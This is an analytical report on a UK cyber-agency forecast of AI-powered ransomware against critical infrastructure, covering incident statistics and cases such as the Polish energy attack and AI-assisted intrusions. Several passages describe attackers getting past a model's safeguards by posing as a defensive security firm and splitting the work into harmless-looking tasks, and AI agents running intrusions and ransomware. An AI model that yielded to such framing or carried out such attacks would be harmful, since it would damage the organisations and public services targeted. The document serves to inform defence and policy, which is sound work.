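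The 75% is a share of the cases the NCSC managed, so it does not mean that states carry out three quarters of all attacks on British infrastructure. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, which is well placed to find foreign spies, while the police deal with many lesser crimes. The Record quotes Horne as saying his teams were "regularly finding and stopping breaches, before their intent becomes clear". Some of the state cases may therefore involve hidden access that has caused no disruption so far but that an attacker could use in a future conflict. In April Horne said most nationally significant incidents now came "directly or indirectly" from states, but he also told the conference that criminal threats such as ransomware remained the most common risk to organisations.

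The remaining 50 or so incidents probably matter more for the ransomware forecast, although hackers working for states sometimes use ransomware too. The NCSC's 2024 review mentions American warnings about Iran-based groups that had used ransomware against health care and finance. Horne did not say how many of the 200 incidents involved ransomware.

The 2024 review gives ransomware figures for all sectors. The NCSC received 317 reports of ransomware activity that year, managed 20 incidents and rated 13 of them nationally significant. The sectors that reported most were academia, manufacturing, IT, law, charities and construction, most of which are not on the government's list of critical sectors.

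The earlier example assumed 20 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure in the 26 months to the end of 2028. At the 2024 rate, the NCSC would manage about 43 ransomware incidents of all kinds in that time, and if a quarter of them hit infrastructure, there would be about 11 such attacks rather than 20. Each attack would then need about a 16% chance of involving AI-powered malware, instead of 9%, to give an 85% chance that at least one did. That is still not a demanding figure if AI-written code counts as AI-powered malware. The number of relevant attacks would also be higher if those too minor for NCSC support could fulfil the forecast.

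### The attacks that never become cases

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, or about 25 organisations for every incident the agency helped with. Organisations sign up for the free, automated service, so the number of alerts depends partly on how many have joined. A suspected compromise might be a criminal preparing to lock all of a company's files, a single infected laptop or a false alarm.

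Comparing the 8,500 organisations with the about 12,000 Early Warning alerts in the 2024 review would not show whether attacks had increased. The alerts concerned vulnerable services, meaning systems that an attacker might be able to enter, while the 8,500 organisations had signs that somebody might already have got in.

In 2024 the incident team also sent 542 individual notifications to organisations, more than twice as many as the year before. Almost half concerned activity that typically comes before ransomware, which gave the recipients a chance to remove the intruder's software before it locked anything. If such warnings work, they reduce the number of serious incidents even when criminals attempt just as many attacks. They could explain some of the fall in 2026, though the agency has published no estimate of how many attacks its warnings stopped.

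Other attacks never reach the NCSC. A company may not notice a break-in, or may pay the ransom and keep quiet. The NCSC tells victims in a brochure that it is not a regulator, so it relies heavily on their willingness to come forward. When the six categories came in, the agency also asked victims of attacks below category 3 to report them to Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: New Categorization Framework Will Improve Cyber-Response*. The NCSC's count is therefore much more likely to include a crisis in a hospital group than a wave of small thefts.

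Outsiders have little chance of checking the records. The NCSC's brochure says its information is exempt from Freedom of Information requests. This exemption lets victims speak frankly, but it also prevents researchers from counting the cases again under one consistent definition.

### How attackers got in

The casework is more useful as evidence of attackers' methods, because investigators can often trace how an intruder entered. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the 2026 review began in one of four ways:

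- The attacker exploited a public-facing application, such as a website or customer portal that anyone on the internet can reach.
- The attacker used phishing, a deceptive message that persuades someone to reveal a password or open a harmful file.
- The attacker misused a valid account, for example by logging in with a stolen password.
- The attacker exploited a remote service, such as the system through which staff connect to the office network from home.

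These classes are broad, so it isn't surprising that they cover most incidents. The remaining 12% could include dishonest employees, infected suppliers or cases in which nobody found out how the attackers got in, rather than exotic attacks. Constantin doesn't give each class's share, which would help in choosing remedies, because a patch can close a flaw in a customer portal but does nothing about a stolen password.

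Earlier records show much the same methods. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that the "vast majority" of attacks still used well-known techniques against commonly understood weaknesses. In *Understanding the threat* (2026), it sums up the past ten years as a story of "both remarkable continuity and change", and the methods of entry account for much of the continuity.

The attackers and their aims have changed more. The agency says states now cause most of the worst incidents. Some criminals have stopped locking victims' files and now only threaten to publish stolen data. In 2024 the NCSC learned of 347 cases of data theft or extortion, compared with 317 reports of ransomware activity.

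This record fits Horne's view that AI has brought no new methods of attack, but it cannot show how often attackers used AI. A criminal can write a phishing email alone or ask a chatbot to do it, and the investigator will record phishing in both cases. Similarly, an attack through a website flaw will be recorded the same way whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. The 88% is compatible with attackers using AI in no attacks or in almost every one.

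The severity categories would not show whether an attack used AI either. An attack on a small supplier that did little damage might fulfil the forecast but be classed as category 5, which the police handle and which does not count as nationally significant.

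## Past attacks on essential services and large firms

Reports on individual attacks show the effects on people who depend on the victim, which yearly counts do not. Attackers took control of machines in Poland in December 2025 and in French supermarkets in October 2026. At a London medical laboratory in 2024 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025, most of the harm came from the loss of ordinary computer systems.

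### Power and heat in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather in Poland, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers set out to destroy and demanded no ransom.

Each farm had a device that combined a firewall with a gateway for remote maintenance. Its login page was accessible from the internet and required only a password. Some of the devices also had flaws that had been known for a long time. The attackers reset all the devices, which erased most of the logs, so nobody can be sure which weakness they used. CERT Polska noted that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so a single stolen password may have given access to many farms.

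Once inside, the attackers corrupted or deleted the software on controllers that still had their default passwords. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, although the farms kept generating electricity. At some sites, the computer that displays the substation's status had its own password. The attackers failed to guess it and left that machine undamaged.

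Someone had been inside the large plant's network since spring 2025 and had copied its password database in July, though CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same group. On 29 December the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys files. Security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, but it also failed.

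According to Constantin, the NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. That number is doubtful. CERT Polska says the large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and it found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The plant also generates electricity, and the NCSC may have its own estimate, but the figure seems to count heating customers as people who would have lost power. It is also unclear whether the wiper would have cut off the heat, since it attacked office computers and servers. Losing the heating in a snowstorm could be more dangerous than a power cut.

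The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they moved from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network was set up to let any device on it contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

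Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was so short that no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska gives no cost figure, but it warns that the same network settings are common in Poland and probably abroad. The heat plant could have changed its own default password, but it depended on the grid operator to keep outsiders off the shared network.

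Poland is also the only one of the four cases with evidence of AI in the malware. At the manufacturer, which the attackers seem to have picked simply because they could get in, they used a different wiper from the one at the plant. CERT Polska concluded that an AI model had probably written the part that overwrites files, because its style differed from the rest and it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. That part overwrote only about two thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

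Attackers had therefore used AI-powered malware, in the loosest sense of the term, in a sabotage campaign almost a year before the NCSC published its forecast, and it gave them no visible advantage. The evidence that AI helped to write it is clumsy comments in the code, which a more careful programmer would have deleted, so AI may also have helped to write the other wiper without leaving any sign.

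The attackers' identity is in some dispute. The UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and CERT Polska traced the attackers' infrastructure to a group that other specialists link to that unit. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. Since experts disagree about who carried out such a closely studied attack, they will probably also disagree about how much AI contributed to some future attacks.

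### Refrigerators in French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers remotely started the defrost function of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling the food inside (Martin, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, 2026). Early counts came to about 400 shops, mostly Intermarché and Netto. The Paris prosecutor's office later reported around 700 victims (Martin, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, 2026).

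The attackers got in through internet-accessible refrigeration controllers. The first reports concerned equipment from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attack hit a "limited number" of systems, most of them older products, and did not affect Danfoss's own network. Within days, controllers from a second manufacturer, Copeland, were also found to be affected. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, described a shop near Bordeaux where attackers had changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C. A technician there watched several settings change every second.

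That speed suggests automation but not necessarily AI, and Horne said the French attack was not an AI attack. A second wave on 2 November hit more than 50 shops in Belgium and others in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A spokesperson for Belgium's cyber security agency told Martin that the agency did not yet know who the attackers were or whether they had used AI.

Amir Preminger of Claroty, a company that protects industrial systems, told Poireault that he did not think the attack was sophisticated. He thought it was deliberate, because entering a wrong number by mistake would not start a defrost.

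The weakness was already publicly known. Claroty's researchers had earlier counted more than 2,700 Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet, Martin reported, and the American cyber security agency had published a warning about three flaws in 2025, though nobody has established whether the attackers used them. In an October 2025 newsletter, Danfoss wrote about earlier attacks through its controllers on supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel. It also announced a "hard End of Service" for old products, explaining that continued support would bring new legal duties to supply security updates.

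Putting refrigerators online helps shops keep the timestamped temperature records and alarms that European rules require, and lets engineers fix faults without a visit. A shop could do all this without leaving the refrigerator's controller open to strangers, for example by letting engineers in only through a protected connection. But a shopkeeper may not know that the controller is online, because an installer set it up years ago.

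Three days after the first attack, many French shops were still struggling with disrupted stock. In Belgium, an installation company said the affected units needed physical changes as well as new software, so someone had to visit each shop. The only loss figures come from a small specialist site, where Lazzaroni (2026), in *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d’Intermarché*, reported losses of tens of thousands of euros at one shop in the Alsatian town of Haguenau and more than €200,000 at another. If all 700 victims lost between €50,000 and €200,000, the total would be €35 million to €140 million. The true total could well be lower, because reporters tend to hear about the worst cases.

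The attackers could have done more harm by faking the temperature readings. Claroty's researchers showed that a compromised controller can switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. In October, shopkeepers could see that the food had thawed and threw it away, but some might have sold it if the readings had looked normal.

### A blood laboratory and a carmaker

In June 2024 a ransomware gang locked computers at Synnovis, a company that carries out blood tests for large hospitals in south-east London. Its laboratory machines could still analyse samples, but staff could not send the results electronically and had to use paper, which is far slower. Surgeons cannot safely start many operations unless they can get matching blood quickly. According to POST, the attack led hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective (planned) procedures.

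The disruption lasted for months. King's College Hospital said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death, and Synnovis put its costs at about £33 million. This is the only one of the four attacks with a publicly acknowledged link to a death. The attackers did not need to access any hospital's own network.

The attack on JLR in late summer 2025 stopped the company's British factories for about five weeks. JLR shut down many of its own systems to contain the intrusion. Neither JLR nor Synnovis appears to have published a full account of how the attackers got in, and no public evidence connects either attack to AI.

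JLR reported direct costs of about £196 million, according to Constantin, which covers its spending on dealing with the attack but not the lost profit on cars it failed to build. In October 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body backed by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. This estimate includes lost production at JLR and losses at suppliers, dealers and local businesses, more than 5,000 organisations in all. The centre calculated it using a model that relied on assumptions about how quickly production would recover.

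The NCSC said that the attack contributed to the UK's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025, which is plausible. The UK produces roughly £750 billion of goods and services in a quarter, so growth of 0.1% is worth about £750 million. The £196 million alone would hardly have affected growth. But if half of the £1.9 billion fell in the third quarter and was all lost output, the attack would have taken about 0.13 percentage points off growth. Some of that should have come back later as the factories caught up. Many other things also affect quarterly growth, so nobody can say exactly how much of the weakness the attack caused.

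Many of the people hurt by these two attacks had no control over the security of the organisations attacked. Patients could not choose where the hospital sent their blood, and a small firm that made parts for JLR could have lost its main customer for weeks even if its own security was perfect. A board that considers only its own company's losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than is best for the country. This supports part of Horne's complaint about "tech on the cheap", but it also suggests that warning boards about their own interests may not be enough.

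### From office computers to machines

Criminals usually aim ransomware at the computers that staff use for email, orders, records and payroll. The OT that runs the machinery is often on a separate network and includes controllers that ordinary ransomware cannot run on. Yet a business can rarely run its machines for long without the office systems. Even if a car factory's robots still work, its staff need to know which parts to fit to which car and when the next delivery will arrive. Managers may also switch off healthy systems to stop an infection spreading. A gang can therefore stop production, and put itself in a strong position to demand money, without knowing anything about the machinery.

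Deliberate physical damage takes more work. An attacker has to find a path to the OT, learn what each controller does, and overcome the staff and equipment that keep the process safe. The group at the smaller Polish plant explored for a week and still could not connect to some of the motor controls because its information about them was incomplete. It stopped the turbine but did not wreck it. The operators were on site and had working backups.

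The supermarket attackers faced few of these obstacles. The controllers were connected directly to the internet, hundreds of shops used the same few models, and the equipment already had a function that would thaw the food. A method that worked in one shop would therefore work in many others. Power stations are usually harder to attack because each has a different combination of equipment that the attacker has to study. AI could reduce that effort if it can read manuals and recognise equipment reliably, but it cannot prevent an operator from closing a valve by hand.

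A ransomware gang seldom has a motive to destroy equipment, because it makes money by selling victims a way to restore their systems, and no victim will pay for a key to restart a wrecked turbine. If the NCSC's forecast comes true, the attack will probably resemble the one on Synnovis more than the one in Poland, causing a lasting shortage of some service but leaving the machines behind it intact. That would still be serious, though perhaps less dramatic than Horne's examples of dams and sluice gates.

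### The £14.7 billion estimate

The NCSC cited government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which commissioned the research and published it in November 2025, said that a significant attack costs the victim more than £190,000 on average, which adds up to that total across the economy, or about 0.5% of GDP.

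The total is therefore an average scaled up to the whole country. Dividing £14.7 billion by £190,000 gives about 77,000 attacks a year. The NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents in its latest year, so "significant" must mean something much milder here than in the agency's own categories. Most of the estimated cost comes from attacks that the NCSC never handles.

The number of attacks and the cost per attack are both uncertain. Companies do not have to make most attacks public, and those that answer surveys may not know what an attack cost them. If the true number of attacks were half the estimate, the total cost would fall to about £7 billion.

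The average is also very sensitive to rare disasters. A single attack on the scale of JLR's, at £1.9 billion, would add about 13% to the annual total and raise the average cost of an attack by roughly £25,000. A sample of a few hundred firms could easily miss an event like that, or include one and exaggerate how common it is. The real annual cost could plausibly be half or double the official figure.

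The £14.7 billion total is also a poor guide to how much a particular company should spend. If the UK has about 5.5 million businesses, the average is about £2,700 each. A window cleaner with one laptop stands to lose far less than that in a typical year, and a carmaker or hospital supplier far more. The estimate covers every kind of attack on every kind of organisation, most of them outside critical infrastructure, and does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. It is a fair reason to take cyber security seriously, but it is not evidence for or against the 2028 forecast.

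### How close the cases come to the forecast

To fulfil the forecast, an attack must involve ransomware, AI-powered malware and British critical infrastructure. The table shows which of these criteria each case would meet if it happened in the UK.

| Case | Ransomware? | AI in the malware? | Critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2025 | No, the attackers wanted destruction | Probably, in one part of one wiper | Probably for a large plant, less likely for a single wind farm, no for the manufacturer |
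| French supermarkets, 2026 | No, no reported demand for money | No evidence | Food is on the list, but a single shop would not count |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Yes | No evidence | Probably, as a key supplier to hospitals |
| JLR, 2025 | Not confirmed | No evidence | No, car making is not on the list |

The Synnovis attack comes closest to fulfilling the forecast. If the attackers had used an AI model to help write their ransomware and had struck in 2027 instead of 2024, the forecast would have come true on its loosest reading, but the harm to patients would have been the same. The JLR attack probably did more economic damage than the other three combined, yet a repeat of it using the most advanced AI agent would not fulfil the forecast. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

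The four cases show that attackers can cause severe harm without AI. AI may therefore matter little, since default passwords and open login pages already give attackers what they need. But AI could still matter because a country has many sites with such weaknesses, and attackers have so far had time to exploit only a few of them. If AI makes the rest easy to find and exploit, attacks like those on the refrigerators could become much more common without becoming more sophisticated. The cases are consistent with both arguments, and choosing between them would require evidence about what attackers now do with AI and how well it works.

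The cases also cannot show how often to expect such attacks. People study them because they did harm, while attacks that fail early are rarely reported. Some successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first attributed the turbine's stoppage to a mistake by contractors working there, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of that day's attacks on the wind farms. Without those attacks, the stoppage might have been recorded as a maintenance error.

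## Recorded use of AI by China, Russia and criminals

In the 2026 review, the NCSC called China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK and Russia the most audacious threat. According to Constantin, it also wrote that groups linked to Iran show how cyber operations can cause indiscriminate disruption at scale. As Horne had said in April, criminals remain the most common risk to organisations. The NCSC's judgement about AI and critical national infrastructure (CNI) concerned only China, which it considers the state best placed to use AI against British CNI and highly likely to intend to.

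In his speech, Horne said Russia was making sustained attempts to get into British military networks and Iran was acting against people it regards as a threat, according to *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In April he had called China "a peer competitor in cyberspace", The Record reported. Most of these remarks concern general skill and boldness. For evidence of how these actors use AI, outsiders have to rely on the cases that companies and governments have published since 2025.

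### Access kept for later

Horne's main worry about states and infrastructure is prepositioning, which means quietly breaking into a system and keeping the access for later use. The Record reported that in his June lecture he described it as "establishing footholds within technology that underpins critical national infrastructure" to cause mass disruption during a conflict.

His example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure. In 2024 American agencies said the group had stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water operators. The hackers mostly logged in with real accounts and used tools already on the machines, so security software had little to detect. Nobody has published evidence that the group used AI, and much of the work predates AI models that could have helped.

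AI agents are currently poorly suited to prepositioning because they work fast, try many things and make mistakes, all of which can attract attention. A state that had spent five years hiding in an electricity company's network would take a large risk by running an unsupervised agent there. It could still use AI on its own computers, for example to study stolen network plans, without the victim seeing any sign of it. The lack of AI in the known cases is therefore weak evidence that China does not use it for prepositioning.

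The Record reported that leaked Chinese technical documents outline efforts to build AI systems that can move through defended networks without detection. The documents support the NCSC's judgement about intent, but they do not show that such a system works.

### China's use of Claude

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed the best-documented state operation in November 2025. It said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations that September. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a small number of them.

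The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve moving from scouting to breaking in.

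The model also made errors, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If people do 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain must have been smaller, because Anthropic estimated people's share of tactical work rather than of working hours, and checking false claims takes time. But even a doubling would matter to an intelligence service with more targets than skilled staff.

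Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations search their own records for the same attackers. Dan Tentler doubted that hackers could get so much out of models that often refused or failed to help everyone else. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and published the case to help others strengthen their defences.

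Beaumont's complaint still stands, since outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the attribution to China and for the 80 to 90% figure. Tentler's doubt is now hard to defend, because by November 2026 government agencies in three countries had reported break-ins in which AI agents did much of the work.

In a case closer to critical infrastructure, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese actor had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and had probably compromised large telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems there. The actor used Claude mostly for advice and programming. Chinese hackers have kept using AI in this more limited way. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described SilkParasite, an espionage campaign in Central Asia with links to China. Bitdefender judged that human engineers had built the tools and used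 AI to work faster.

These cases are strong evidence that Chinese groups use AI for spying, and they have probably used it against an infrastructure operator. None shows them using it to disrupt a service or to prepare a disruption in Britain. The NCSC has published no evidence of that.

China denies such accusations. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy, who accused Western countries of leading the effort to turn AI into a weapon. The article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive operations. If the report is right, Anthropic, the main public source on Chinese misuse of AI, works with one of China's chief opponents. The American operations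 would hardly weaken the NCSC's judgement, though, because a rival power would have every reason to do the same.

### Russian malware that consults a model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program that hackers had sent to Ukrainian government and defence bodies. The team called it LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. Both link it to APT28, a group within Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

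While it ran, the program sent written requests to Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, through the AI platform Hugging Face. The model returned commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents, which the program then carried out. In November 2025 Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

Having a model write commands during an attack can help malware avoid detection, because security software often recognises malware by fixed patterns in its code, and the model's commands can differ each time. But defenders can notice the malware's requests to the model, and the service providing the model can block them. The commands requested were also simple enough for any competent programmer to write in advance. APT28 seems to have been experimenting and probably gained little.

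Google reported another experimental malware program, PROMPTFLUX, which prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that security software would not recognise it. Parts of the program were unfinished, and Google found no sign that it could break into a network. Google did not attribute it to a state.

The Polish attack of December 2025, which the UK blames on Russia's FSB, used a wiper that an AI model had probably helped to write. Published cases link Russian services to two forms of AI-powered malware and to a destructive campaign against energy companies, while the Chinese cases mainly involve espionage with an AI agent or assistant. Based only on published attacks on infrastructure, Russia would be the greater concern, but the NCSC may still be right that China is better placed, since it has more skilled hackers and a much stronger AI industry.

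There is less evidence about Iran's use of AI. In January 2025 Google said that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state-backed hackers it tracked, but they mostly used it for research and writing messages. Their heavy use is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

### Where AI saves ransomware gangs work

Several kinds of specialist usually take part in a ransomware attack. Developers write the ransomware and run the website where they threaten to publish stolen files. Access brokers break into organisations or collect stolen passwords, then sell that access. Affiliates rent the ransomware, spread through the victim's network, copy its data and lock its files. They typically keep most of the ransom and pay the developers a share. Other people negotiate with victims or launder the money.

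Experienced criminals don't need AI to get ransomware, because developers already rent it out and the code of several older programs has leaked. AI helps newcomers more. In August 2025 Anthropic described a UK-based seller who had used Claude to build ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without the model. Anthropic named no victims, so the ransomware may have been a poor product that few people bought.

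AI could save more time in the affiliates' part of an attack. They may spend days inside a network, working out which accounts control which machines and where the backups are. They also have to read enough of the stolen data to judge what the victim would pay to keep secret. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* lists the uses of AI the NCSC had identified by May 2025: researching flaws, scouting victims, developing malware and writing deceptive messages. Laundering money and gaining other criminals' trust are harder to hand over to a model.

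The phrase "AI-powered malware" draws attention to the malware, which is the part of an experienced gang's work that AI helps least. A gang could do more damage by using AI for nearly everything except the ransomware, but someone who read the NCSC's forecast literally might not count that attack as fulfilling it.

### The extortion campaign of 2025

In the summer of 2025, one criminal used AI to do most of an affiliate's job. Anthropic reported in August that this person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The model helped find ways into their systems and collect passwords, and it disguised a hacking tool to keep security software from recognising it.

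It then read the victims' financial records, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not lock any files, so the victims could presumably keep working.

Seventeen victims is a lot for one person or even a small group. Gangs that don't use AI manage similar numbers, but they need several people with different skills. Anthropic did not publish how many victims paid, which would be the best measure of whether the method was worth copying.

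### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. As it ran, the program used an openly available OpenAI model to write small scripts that searched, copied and encrypted the victim's files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had not seen it in a real attack.

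The program turned out to be a New York University research project, built to test whether a language model could plan and carry out a ransomware attack. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves. ESET updated its announcement about a week later. The company had said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept or work in progress, but many headlines left this out.

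PromptLock showed that the idea works in a laboratory. The researchers estimated that one complete attack would cost about $0.70 at a commercial model's usual price. PromptLock is not a recorded attack, and it is not evidence of what criminals were doing in 2025. It also shows how hard it can be to tell from a program alone who made it and why.

### Two ransomware attacks in 2026

The next claimed first has much better evidence. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a company's database and demanded a ransom. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells security for cloud computing.

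The agent got in through a publicly known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It collected passwords, then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining the agent's reasons for each step. People rarely write such comments in code they will use only once.

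The timing is even harder to explain without AI. When a login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to work out two possible causes, write a 15-line correction and send it. A person could have prepared that code in advance only by foreseeing that failure. The agent made similarly specific corrections throughout the attack.

Clark calls the operation "end-to-end", which goes too far. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* notes that the agent did not carry out every step, and ITPro reported that the attack still needed a person. Somebody had to set up the agent and its servers. Sysdig also did not learn where the agent got the main password for the victim's database, so a person may have supplied it. The first server appears to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text "planted" for the attacker to read. That would explain why Sysdig could record so much of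 the attack but not the source of the password.

The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not recover the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from programmers' manuals. It belongs to a real wallet, but the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger.

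A gang whose agents fail to keep the decryption key could lose much of its income, because victims may stop trusting that paying works. The mistake also makes the attack worse for the victim, since encrypted data is effectively destroyed without a key. A hospital hit by the same error would depend entirely on its backups.

The other attack took place in Britain in September 2026, when an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school estate, a group of schools with separate networks. Baciu published Bitdefender's investigation in *3AM Hits European Schools* on 3 November, the day Horne launched the review. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* that the attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines. Coker (2026) reported in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that they also took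 financial data.

Bitdefender thinks a person and an AI model shared the work. When a command failed, the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, whether changing a single detail or rewriting the whole command. A person would normally take longer over a complete rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task, which would fit a person deciding what to do next. The attacker also communicated with the schools' backup software in a way that did not match the maker's instructions, a mistake typical of a model working from memory.

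Baciu cautioned that the investigators could not examine the attacker's computer, so they do not know which model was involved or whether someone was copying text to and from a chatbot. A person could do that in forty seconds. In the Sysdig case, the steps in the failed-login episode were 11 to 19 seconds apart, which leaves much less time for copying.

Nothing suggests that AI had any part in 3AM's encryption program, and most of the other tools were built into Windows. If the same affiliate used the same methods on a hospital in 2027, the NCSC would have to decide whether that was "AI-powered malware", because the malware would be conventional but AI might have done much of the spreading.

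### Attacks by AI agents in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, three weeks after the review came out, the British NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let an AI model plan and run a series of hacking tools, against organisations in several sectors. Developers designed the frameworks for authorised security tests, but criminals can combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

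This weakens the best reason for doubting the forecast, which was that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws as more were discovered. The review's figures could not have shown the change, because they cover the year to 31 August. But the NCSC published no numbers, and some of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may come from attackers who would have struck anyway and have switched to AI tools, so the total number of attacks may not have risen.

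The agency also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attackers used exposed passwords, missing login checks and badly configured systems. Some attacks interrupted websites or other online services, and others gave the attackers access they could use again. These attacks fit the review's prediction that attackers would use AI mainly to extend existing methods.

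The most relevant cases for critical infrastructure come from Switzerland, whose cyber security agency is also called the NCSC. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss agency confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. The agency reported no major disruption, did not name the victims and did not know who the attackers were.

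The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice of 24 November, said that the agents had got in every time, but within two days the count had changed to four out of five. The agency didn't explain the difference, though a fifth, unsuccessful case may have come to light after the notice. Four out of five is a poor estimate of how often agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and few organisations report failed attempts.

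Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, quotes Switzerland's cyber chief as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. But a forgotten password in a public file is enough, and few large organisations can be sure they have none. The Swiss agency said agents can run many attacks at once and switch methods when defences respond, which leaves staff less time to react.

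Italy's computer security incident response team issued a similar warning that week. In cases the team had observed, AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. Each step looked like normal use, so defenders had to look for unusual patterns across steps, such as the order of requests or the amount of data leaving the network.

The British, Italian and Swiss agencies all mentioned Artex, one of the new attack frameworks, but the Swiss agency named it only as an example and did not link it to its five cases. Martin writes that Artex was also reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission. The Hacker News has linked the tool to Chinese hackers, but people outside China can get it too, so its use does not identify the attacker. As more groups use the same public tools, investigators will find it harder to tell state attackers from criminals.

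### The cases and the forecast

The table compares the main cases with the three meanings of "AI-powered malware". It leaves out the Polish attack, which fits the loosest one.

| Case | How the attackers used AI | Ransomware? | Critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, reported 2025 | Model gave advice and wrote code | No, spying | Yes, telecommunications |
| UK ransomware seller, 2025 | Model wrote the malware | Yes | No known victims |
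| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Malware called a model while running | No, spying | Government and defence bodies in Ukraine |
| PromptLock, 2025 | Malware called a model while running | Yes, but a university prototype | No victims |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Agent ran much of the attack | Theft and threats, no locked files | Health care and emergency services among the victims |
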